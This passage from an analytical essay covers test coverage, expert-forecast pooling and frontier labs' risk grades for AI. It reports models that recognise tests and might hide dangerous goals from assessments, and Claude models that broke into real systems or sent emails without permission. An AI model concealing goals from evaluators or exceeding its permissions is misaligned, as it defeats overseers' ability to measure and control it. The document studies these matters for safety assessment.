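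The guarantee requires test tasks drawn at random from real use, though Li and colleagues also allow testers to include some tasks more often than they occur in use, if the testers know by how much and correct for it. For example, if database tasks make up 50% of the tests but 2% of real work, a new failure on one of them counts as 0.04 of a failure. Testers cannot correct for a kind of task that has no chance of appearing in the tests.

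### A range for unrepresentative tests

Suppose a share λ of the company's real tasks is unlike its tests, while the rest have the failure rate p that applies under test conditions. If the unlike tasks have a failure rate r, the overall rate in use is

(1 − λ)p + λr

The tests provide no information about r, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The rate in use therefore lies between

(1 − λ)p and (1 − λ)p + λ

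This is the ε-contamination model applied to tasks instead of priors. For the coding agent, p is at most about 0.3%, so if 1% of real tasks are unlike the tests, the upper end is 0.99 × 0.3% + 1%, or about 1.3%.

| Share of real tasks unlike the tests (λ) | Upper end after 1,000 clean tasks | Upper end after unlimited clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 1% |
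| 10% | 10.3% | 10% |

The last column shows that more tests of the same kind cannot bring the upper end below λ. With λ at 1%, even a million clean tasks would leave the upper end at about 1%. The company would do better to spend its money on finding out what the tests don't cover.

Unrepresentative tests weaken the evidence from good results more than from bad ones. After a clean record, a λ of 1% more than quadruples the upper end of the range for the rate in use. If the true rate under test conditions is 3%, the same λ gives a range of 2.97% to 3.97%, which is still bad. To argue that the rate in use might be as low as 0.5%, optimistic experts would have to claim that at least 83% of real work is unlike the tests. Worried experts need a much smaller λ to justify distrusting a clean record.

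The λ range is too crude when the company knows exactly how the tests differ from real work. For example, if database tasks make up half the tests but 2% of real work, at most 4% of real work can follow the same mix as the tests, so λ is at least 96% and the range is too wide to be useful. The company can solve this problem by estimating the failure rate separately for each kind of task and using the λ range only for differences that nobody has measured.

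Tests that include a few of the unusual tasks may not help much. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, writes the risk in use as the same kind of mixture and gives the example of a self-driving car that rarely encounters snow in testing, then goes to an owner in a snowy region. Similarly, two coding agents might behave identically except on one kind of task, where the first never fails and the second always does. If no test includes this kind of task, both agents get the same results, and any estimate based on those results will be wrong for at least one of them.

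Let e be the share of such tasks in the tests and λ their share in real use. Srivastava proves that, after m random tests, the expected error of any estimate is at least

(λ/4) · (1 − e)^m

for at least one of the two agents. If the tasks make up 1% of real work but one in 10,000 tests, the error after 1,000 tests is at least 0.23 percentage points. That is nearly as large as the 0.3% limit itself. The company would need about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of including even one such task. This is a worst case, and a tester who suspected a problem with that kind of task could simply test it directly.

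### Finding a limit for λ

Records of real use are the most direct evidence. The company could draw 300 tasks at random from its logs and ask reviewers whether each resembles something in the tests. If they all do, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper limit on λ of about 1%. This limit and the 95% limit on p each allow a 5% chance of error, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%. The result depends heavily on what the reviewers count as similar, which is hard to judge, as the tiny rewordings that changed Phi-4's answers show.

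Comparing the mix of tasks in tests and in use reduces the need for judgement. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) measures the distance between the two as half the sum of the absolute differences between their category shares. If database tasks make up 1% of the tests and 2% of real work, and all other tasks form a single category, the distance is one percentage point. The failure rate in use can then differ from the test rate by at most one percentage point, provided that tasks in the same category are equally likely to fail in both. Narrower categories make this assumption more plausible but require more data.

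Developers can also build their tests from the records. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, removed the last reply from each and had a new model write it instead. Their forecasts of how often a model would misbehave after release were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous release. The worst forecast was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This happened 35 times per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7.

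When Williams and colleagues removed the effect of differences between the simulated and real software environments, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked were not the main cause of the largest errors. This suggests that earlier conversations can represent conversations with the next release fairly well. But the main forecasts left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so they provide little evidence about λ for the company's agent.

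Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and outside services, and running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. In a separate study, Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the agent's tool responses. When that model had access to the original code and past tool responses, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance. Even a perfect simulation would not show what people will do with a more capable agent, or reliably catch a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

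Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, turn to public ones instead. In Williams and colleagues' tests, forecasts from public conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private ones.

Without good records, the company can run the same tasks in different repositories, with different tools and differently worded instructions. If the failure rate changes a lot, p depends on details that will also vary in real use, and the company should allow for a larger λ. If the rate stays stable, the company has less reason to worry about the details it varied, but the tests don't give a value for λ.

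Reports of real accidents can show that λ is not zero. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 10% of a collection of AI incidents as failures of evaluation. This category includes tests that did not match real use and other problems, such as misleading metrics. According to the paper, it is the category most likely to be underreported, because nothing alerts people to a gap in the tests. The 10% is a share of known incidents, not of real tasks, so it cannot serve as an estimate of λ. Incident reports are more useful for finding kinds of task to add to the tests.

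### Models that recognise tests

Even a test with the right tasks can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, often gave the tests away.

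Suppose the coding agent could tell tests from real use equally well and was careful only when it recognised a test. At most 11 of its 1,000 test tasks would then have looked real to it. Eleven tasks without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 24%, with 95% confidence, so the company would know very little about how the agent behaves in use. The range's λ would be close to 100%, however ordinary the tasks were.

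This calculation assumes the worst case, since a model may recognise tests without behaving any differently. The detection rates alone cannot show whether its behaviour changes, but they do show that the company cannot rule out the problem just by choosing realistic tasks. Tests made from real conversations with a new final reply looked much more like normal use. On all three measures that Williams and colleagues used, their rates of apparent test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

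Some tests may be recognisable whatever their format. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares test scenarios with records of real coding work at the UK's AI Security Institute, to separate clues in the task from clues in the software environment. Testers can make the environment more realistic, but a high-stakes task that nobody yet gives to AI models may still be good evidence of a test.

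Developers also check whether a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares how often its model does this in safety tests and in ordinary use. The rates were similar except in tests of whether the model could be tricked into breaking its rules. But as the report acknowledges, a model that does not mention a test may still have recognised it.

### Can the range be as wide as anyone likes?

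The obvious objection to the λ range is that a critic can make it as wide as they want. Raising λ from 1% to 50% raises the upper end of the failure rate from about 1.3% to 50%, without any new evidence. If λ can take any value, so can the failure rate, and the tests are useless. Li and colleagues make a similar point about their own problem, where past tasks provide no information about future ones if the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one task to the next.

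The objection is correct that λ cannot be estimated from the test results. But reporting the test result as the failure rate in use also assumes that λ is zero, usually without any argument. Stating λ makes the assumption visible, so both sides have to defend the value they choose. A critic who proposes 50% should be able to describe what feature half of the company's real tasks have that its tests lack.

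The company can also start from the failure rate it would accept and work out how large λ can be. Suppose it will release the agent only if the failure rate is at most 0.5%. With p at most 0.3%, the upper end stays within this limit as long as λ is no more than about 0.2%, or one real task in 500. The company and its critics can then focus on whether λ is that low. If reviewers checked about 1,500 randomly chosen tasks from the logs and found none unlike the tests, they could support that limit with 95% confidence.

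Evidence about the unlike tasks would help too. Suppose a permission check independent of the agent would stop at least 90% of serious unauthorised actions on any kind of task. Then the failure rate r on the unlike tasks is at most 10%, and λ could reach about 2% before the upper end passed 0.5%. About 150 logged tasks would be enough to support that value, but the company would also have to show that the check works on tasks the company has never tested.

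## What should be done when the experts disagree with one another?

A company and its critics can settle much of an argument about λ by reading logs, but no logs show whether AI will one day cause a global catastrophe. Experts' probabilities for such a catastrophe can differ by a factor of hundreds. An assessor who reports their views must either show the disagreement or reduce it to one number.

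### A 250-fold gap

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million or yearly world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. At the start, the median probability was 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned participants.

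Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for it was mostly theoretical. The concerned group argued that AI was improving fast, that nobody knew how to make it reliably pursue human goals, and that competition would make developers careless.

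By the end, each group could state the other's arguments well, but the median estimates had moved only to 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously.

The groups agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad. They differed mainly on timing. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would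 be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Based on the participants' own forecasts, the answer would on average reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* suggests that the reduction is small because, if one question could settle much of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

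The researchers built a large gap into the study by choosing sceptics who had earlier put the risk of extinction below 1% and concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. The 250-fold gap therefore does not show how divided AI experts are in general.

### Three ways to report 0.1% and 25%

The assessor could keep both opinions as a credal set, with a lower probability of 0.1% and an upper probability of 25%. The assessor then doesn't have to judge who is more reliable. Levi would also include every weighted average of the two opinions.

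Linear pooling chooses one of those averages. With equal weights, the result is 12.55%.

Logarithmic pooling takes a geometric average of the probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question with equal weights, this amounts to

pooled odds = √(first expert's odds × second expert's odds)

The sceptic's odds are 1 to 999 and the concerned expert's are 1 to 3, so logarithmic pooling gives odds of about 1 to 55, a probability of 1.8%. Linear pooling gives a probability about seven times as high, although both methods treat the experts equally.

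The table shows the effect of lowering the sceptic's figure to one in a billion, the lowest initial forecast in the study. The last column goes back to the sceptic's 0.1% and adds a worrying test result that both experts consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

| Treatment | 0.1% and 25% | One in a billion and 25% | 0.1% and 25%, after the test result |
|---|---|---|---|
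| Credal set | 0.1% to 25% | 0.0000001% to 25% | 1.0% to 77% |
| Linear pooling | 12.55% | 12.5% | 39% or 59% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 1.8% | 0.002% | 15% |

The linear average barely changes when the sceptic is more extreme, while the logarithmic pool falls by a factor of about 1,000. An assessor who chooses between them is therefore also choosing how much influence to give very small probabilities.

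Linear pooling gives two answers in the last column because the order of the steps matters. The answer is 39% if the experts update on the test result before the assessor averages their probabilities, and 59% if the assessor averages first and then updates. Logarithmic pooling gives 15% in either order. This independence from order is called external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, note that without it, someone could manipulate the group's opinion by choosing when to reveal evidence.

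The 59% has a sensible explanation, however. The concerned expert gave the worrying result a higher probability, so averaging first has the same effect as raising that expert's weight from 50% to 76% after the test. For this reason, Elkin and Pettigrew doubt in *Opinion Pooling* (2024) that the order problem is a decisive objection to linear pooling. They also show that a logarithmic pool can depend on how the question divides the outcomes. In their example, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling over no rain, light rain and heavy rain as three separate outcomes puts the chance of no rain slightly above 50%.

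Using the credal set avoids the need to choose a compromise between the experts, but the test does little to settle their disagreement. Both experts multiply their odds by ten, so the concerned expert's odds remain 333 times the sceptic's. Their probabilities would come close together only if the evidence were very strong or if they learned something that changed how one of them interpreted the evidence.

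Dietrich and List argue that the choice of pooling rule should depend on what the experts know. Linear pooling can represent a group fairly, but they think it may not use the group's evidence well. Logarithmic pooling suits experts who interpret the same evidence differently. Multiplying the experts' probabilities makes more sense if each expert has private evidence. For example, if several climate experts each moved from a low probability to 90% because of different private evidence, the group's probability should be above 90%, because together they have more evidence than any one of them. The participants in the forecasting study had discussed the same arguments for eight weeks, which favours logarithmic pooling over multiplication.

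### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts for more than a probability. The brief, published in May by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. Each expert divides their confidence among three amounts that add up to 1:

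- C, certainty that a catastrophe will happen
- N, certainty that it will not
- I, ignorance

The expert's belief in catastrophe is C, the strength of the evidence for it. The plausibility of catastrophe is 1 − N, where N is the strength of the evidence against it. Lohn gives the example of a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, and its plausibility is 4/6. Someone who considers only the three visible sides would give a probability of 1/3.

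Lohn converts certainty of catastrophe (C) and certainty of no catastrophe (N) into a probability with the formula C/(C + N). A probability of 25% could then mean 25% certainty of catastrophe and 75% certainty of none, or it could mean 0.1% certainty of catastrophe, 0.3% certainty of none and 99.6% ignorance. The sceptics and the concerned group could therefore be equally certain of catastrophe despite the 250-fold gap between their probabilities. Both might have C = 0.05%, with N = 49.95% for the sceptics and N = 0.15% for the concerned group. They would then disagree only about how strong the evidence against catastrophe is.

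Nobody asked the participants for these amounts, and Lohn acknowledges that their arguments point to different levels of belief. The conversion to probabilities is also questionable. Splitting each group's ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give about 25% and 50%, and most of the 250-fold gap would disappear.

### Combining experts at 15% and 20%

Lohn then combines the estimates of two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If neither admits any ignorance, they are 85% and 80% certain that it will not happen. The combination rules multiply each of one expert's percentages by each of the other's.

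| | Second expert: catastrophe (20%) | Second expert: no catastrophe (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: catastrophe (15%) | 3%, agreement | 12%, conflict |
| First expert: no catastrophe (85%) | 17%, conflict | 68%, agreement |

The conflict adds up to 29%. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the remaining 71%, so belief in catastrophe is 3/71, or 4.2%. Plausibility is also 4.2%, because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 3% + 29%, or 32%.

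Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, even though neither expert went below 15%, because it multiplies the experts' odds when neither states any ignorance. This treats 50% as the neutral starting point and each expert's lower figure as separate evidence against catastrophe. Suppose instead that both experts started from a shared estimate of 10%, and that separate evidence raised it to 15% for one and 20% for the other. Updating the shared estimate on both pieces of evidence would give about 28%. An assessor therefore needs to know the experts' starting estimates as well as their final ones.

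The answer also depends on what the experts meant by the rest of their confidence. Lohn works through two other readings. In one, the remaining 85% and 80% are pure ignorance. In the other, the analyst considers both experts only 30% reliable and treats the other 70% as ignorance.

| Reading of the experts' 15% and 20% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
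| No ignorance | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The same two statements can thus produce a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. This supports Lohn's main recommendation to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. It also shows how risky it is for an analyst to guess those two answers from a single probability.

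### Problems with the combination rules

Yager's rule widens the range as conflict increases, but its measure of conflict does not measure disagreement. If two experts both say 20% and assign no weight to ignorance, their conflict is 32% and the rule gives a range from 4% to 36%. Experts at 15% and 20% produce less conflict, even though they disagree.

The rules make more sense for witnesses, whom Lohn also discusses. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses one person of a murder, and another who is 75% reliable accuses someone else. If there was only one killer, the witnesses cannot both be reliable, so it is reasonable to discard the 60% chance that both are. But two forecasters who both give a probability of 20% do not contradict each other.

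Both rules also assume that experts provide independent evidence. Suppose ten experts read the same article, and each reports 15% belief in catastrophe and 85% ignorance. Combining their reports as if they were independent gives a belief of 1 − 0.85^10, or 80%, from a single article. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling in such cases, which would leave belief at 15%. But Lohn wrongly says external Bayesianity means that the order of combining experts does not matter. If an assessor pools two experts equally and then pools the result equally with a third, the third gets half the weight, so the order does matter.

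Lohn acknowledges that combining evidence can lead to paradoxes. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh described a well-known kind, in which experts rule out each other's explanations. Suppose one engineer is 99% sure that a user's instruction made the coding agent delete a database, and another is 99% sure that a software bug did. Each gives the remaining 1% to a hacker and nothing to the other's explanation. Dempster's rule assigns 100% belief to the hacker, because that is the only explanation neither engineer excluded. Yager's rule assigns 0.01% to the hacker and the other 99.99% to ignorance, which is much more sensible here.

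Lohn warns that belief and plausibility cannot always be read as lower and upper probabilities, citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory. Belief measures how far the evidence establishes a claim, and a claim can be true without such evidence. For example, an unreliable witness may still have accused the right person. Combining conflicting sources can also produce results that the experts would not accept as probabilities, such as the 4.2%. Pearl nevertheless grants that belief and plausibility provide "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

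If neither group assigns any weight to ignorance, Dempster's rule combines the study's 0.1% and 25% into 0.03%. The concerned group's warning would therefore reduce the estimate to about a third of the sceptics' figure. Yager's rule gives a range of 0.025% to 25%, which is close to the credal set, but its lower end is below both medians. Neither rule suits this study, because the participants had shared their evidence. Lohn's questions are more useful than the rules for combining the answers, although experts have less practice estimating belief and plausibility than probabilities.

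### What an average hides

A decision-maker who sees only the average, 12.55%, cannot tell whether the experts agree on that figure or half of them think the risk is more than 100 times smaller. In the second case, research into who is right could be very valuable. The average also leaves out the groups' similar forecasts for the next thousand years, which might lead both to support protection against slower harms. One sceptic thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

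Averaging can also cause errors in later calculations. Suppose a company has two safeguards and an accident happens only if both fail. Two experts agree that the safeguards fail independently, but one gives each a 1% chance of failing and the other gives each 50%. Averaging these figures gives each safeguard a 25.5% chance of failing, and multiplying gives a 6.5% chance of an accident. But the experts' own figures for an accident are 0.01% and 25%, which average 12.5%. The first result is too low because if one safeguard fails, the pessimist is more likely to be right, so the other safeguard is more likely to fail too. Elkin and Pettigrew show that a set containing only the experts' original opinions preserves their agreement about independence, while a convex set, which includes the averages, does not.

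### One extreme expert

Keeping every opinion gives a lot of power to anyone with an extreme one. Elkin and Pettigrew describe an expert with unsupported views who knows that the group will publish its full range of probabilities. This expert could submit a probability close to 0 or 1 and so widen the range to 1–99%, making it almost useless. Credal sets of this kind have no weights, so the assessor cannot reduce that expert's influence without excluding them.

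Test results may not resolve the disagreement. The initial forecasts in the study ran from one in a billion to 65%. Suppose evidence appeared that every participant considered 1,000 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it was not. The lowest forecast would rise only to one in a million, while the highest would exceed 99.9%.

Publishing the median of each group, as Rosenberg and colleagues do, gives some protection. In a group of 11, one person changing their forecast can move the median only as far as the next forecast. But the median does not help if the organisers choose the groups badly, and it can hide a lone expert who is right. Excluding people who lack credentials is also unreliable, since virologists made the least accurate forecasts of the wet-lab trial.

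Elkin and Pettigrew think the best way to weight opinions in a credal set is far from certain. A reasonable compromise is for the assessor to decide, before collecting forecasts, what evidence or reasoning an expert must supply for their opinion to affect the main range. The assessor can list the other forecasts separately, with the reasons given for them, so that readers can still see any extreme opinions among them.

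## How do frontier risk assessments express uncertainty today?

AI companies rarely publish their experts' individual forecasts with the reasons for each. They usually state a conclusion in words, such as "low risk", or say whether a model has crossed a threshold. Independent researchers have also used probability bands, simulated distributions and single percentages. Only some of these formats can show when prior expectations and test results disagree.

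### Risk grades without numbers

Anthropic publishes reports on catastrophic risk under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) graded four kinds of risk. Anthropic's most capable model at the time was Claude Opus 4.6.

| Kind of risk | Grade in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation | Very low but not negligible |
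| Automated research that speeds up dangerous progress | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic gives no probabilities for these grades, either in its summary or in its argument that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals. The numbers it does give measure other things. It gives an increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the harm sabotage could do. Anthropic does not give a starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 1.5% or from 20% to 30%. It also had a Claude model rate its training tasks from 0 to 100 for how strongly they might encourage a model to seek power. These ratings are not probabilities, and none was above 18.

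Each kind of risk also gets only one grade in the summary table, even though the grade has to cover two quantities that could differ a great deal. One is the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models, and the other is the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

### Joining prior expectations to test results

Anthropic's argument about sabotage is unusually explicit about its prior. It is mainly concerned with goals that a model would pursue and conceal across many situations, and that could lead to a catastrophe. The argument has three main claims:

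1. A model trained by Anthropic's current methods is relatively unlikely to have such goals.
2. An assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of them.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment.

The first claim is the prior. Anthropic bases it on the wide use of earlier models without warning signs, on training tasks that give models little reason to seek power, and on experiments in which researchers tried to produce misaligned models and found it hard to make the misalignment consistent or subtle. The second claim is based on an assessment that used simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring of early use, and tests by outsiders. Anthropic doesn't consider any of the three claims sufficient by itself, but concludes from all three that the chance of dangerous goals is very low.

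Anthropic joins the claims by judgement, without a calculation. Bayes' rule shows what the calculation would look like. Let π be the prior probability that the model has dangerous goals, and h the chance that a model with such goals would pass the assessment. If a model without them always passes, the posterior probability after a pass is

π·h / (π·h + 1 − π)

If "relatively unlikely" means a π between 1% and 20%, and "very unlikely" to hide means an h between 1% and 10%, the posterior lies between 0.01% and 2.4%. Some readers might call both figures very low, although the higher is about 240 times the lower.

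The true range may be wider, because the prior, π, also depends partly on h. The good record of earlier models is reassuring only if those models could not hide their goals either. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could in principle act only in ways that nobody would notice for months, though it considers this very unlikely for current models. If models are better at hiding than Anthropic believes, both the record of earlier models and the assessment of the new one are weaker evidence. If π is 20% and h is 50%, the posterior is 11%. An assessor who wants a cautious range should therefore raise π and h together.

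In the assessment, Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without permission, such as sending emails to finish a task. A separate test, not designed to measure alignment, also found mildly concerning behaviour that Anthropic had not expected from the main assessment. Anthropic attributes most of these problems to overeagerness to complete tasks, which is as likely in a model without hidden goals as in one with them. If so, the results should hardly change the posterior probability that Opus 4.6 has hidden goals. The explanation is plausible, but the grade does not show how much Anthropic's conclusion depends on it.

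Anthropic is less confident about dangerous behaviour that appears only in particular situations, because that part of its argument depends more on which scenarios it tested. λ represented this problem for the coding agent. Anthropic assumes that some rare forms of this behaviour remain undiscovered, and relies on monitoring and other safeguards to limit the harm.

### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026, Anthropic graded the risk from its Claude Mythos Preview model as very low, but higher than for previous models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) then raised the grade for misalignment to low.

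The August report sets out the argument more formally, dividing misalignment into known problems, unknown problems that affect the model's behaviour widely, and unknown problems that appear only in some contexts. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic breaks down the risk from each:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm not prevented

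Anthropic fills in this formula with words. It gives four reasons to doubt that its models have severe and widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make this "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately harmful training and the actual training process each make it "somewhat unlikely". Overall, Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

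Whether four such judgements justify "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose each judgement alone would lower the probability from 50% to 20%, which divides the odds by four. If the four are independent, together they divide the odds by 256 and the probability falls to 0.4%. If they all repeat the same evidence, the probability falls only to 20%. They overlap at least partly, because several depend on the claim that models have little ability to act covertly. According to Zvi, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

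Anthropic said it gave the higher grade because it was more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that the company added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior staff were divided over the decision. Anthropic could have published both positions with their reasons, but the grade shows only the outcome.

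Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July, two weeks before it published the risk report. It later found a fourth that its first search had missed. A search of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

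The incidents were evidence about how the models might behave elsewhere, since they had been willing to break into systems, and the delay in finding the incidents was evidence about how much Anthropic's monitoring misses. The Next Web nevertheless describes the higher grade as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence. In the earlier calculation, an assessor might respond to the incidents by raising the upper limit on h from 10% to 30%. This would widen the range for dangerous goals from 0.01%–2.4% to 0.01%–7.0%. The lower end would not move, so a reader could see that the incidents had made the assessor less sure without ruling out the original conclusion. A change from "very low" to "low" can't show this, because it would look the same if every estimate had gone up.

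Zvi also notes that Anthropic grades the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor planted in the training data, as low. The overall risk cannot be lower than any of its parts, so it would have been at least low even without the incidents. Anthropic could reply that the lower part of "low" is close enough to "very low", but nobody can check this without a numerical scale.

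The August report gives numbers for some things that Anthropic can measure. On a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. These scores alone are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If two models of very different ability would both get nearly full marks, a high score gives no reason to favour one level of ability over the other, and the posterior stays close to the prior however precise the score looks.

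### A grade that changed afterwards

Anthropic also corrected its February grade for weapons risk from very low to low. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that normally block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The February report had not considered these platforms.

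Anthropic looked for actual misuse by having another Claude model check every message people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people Anthropic had asked to probe the models for weaknesses. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The retrospective grade nevertheless went up, which makes sense if it describes the risk Anthropic was running rather than the harm that resulted. Anthropic also said that discovering the error made it think similar problems were more likely. A range built from the February evidence would have covered this error only if the assessors had allowed for problems in places they had not examined. A company could use its own past corrections to estimate how much to allow, but one or two corrections are too few to justify a precise figure.

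### What METR's reviews found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. METR relied partly on weeks of deployment without major incidents, and also on its own measurements of the model's abilities and private evidence from Anthropic.

How reassuring those weeks are depends on how likely a dangerous model was to cause a visible incident in that time. The earlier upper figure for dangerous goals was 2.4%. If a model with such goals had a 50% chance of causing a visible incident, the absence of one lowers the figure to 1.2%. If the chance was 10%, the figure falls only to 2.2%. Nobody has measured this chance, but there is reason for caution, because a later discovery showed that a serious incident could go unnoticed for months. The fourth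 cybersecurity incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, took place in January 2026, before METR's review, but Anthropic did not find it until August. It happened in a test, so it does not contradict METR's statement about deployment.

METR was more critical of another part of the February risk report, in which Anthropic graded the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section did not adequately support this grade. The risk could still have been very low, but the range of probabilities compatible with the evidence Anthropic presented extended higher than the grade implied.

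METR returned to the subject in November with more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had judged that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. So the two could accept the same risk grade while disagreeing about a fact that determines which precautions apply.

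Readers cannot easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing a range, and explaining which interpretation leads to each end, could have conveyed some of this uncertainty without disclosing the evidence.

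Reviewers' independence also varies. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal August report, and Anthropic could veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even so, a reviewer who reads only the company's account of the evidence can find mistakes in its reasoning but is unlikely to discover what the account omits. Treating the company and the reviewer as two independent experts would count much of the same evidence twice.

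### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities and uses early warning tests to detect when a model is approaching them.

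Both systems grade what a model can do, whereas Anthropic's "very low" and "low" describe the risk that remains after safeguards. A model with a dangerous ability may pose little risk because its safeguards are strong, so the companies' labels don't fit on one scale.

A threshold also turns an uncertain judgement into a yes or a no. OpenAI sometimes keeps the uncertainty visible by saying that it cannot rule out a capability. In August, Axios reported that the company was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. In effect, this is a statement about upper probability. The chance that the model had crossed the threshold might have been small or large, but its upper bound was too high to rule out the capability, and readers still have to guess how low that bound would need to be.

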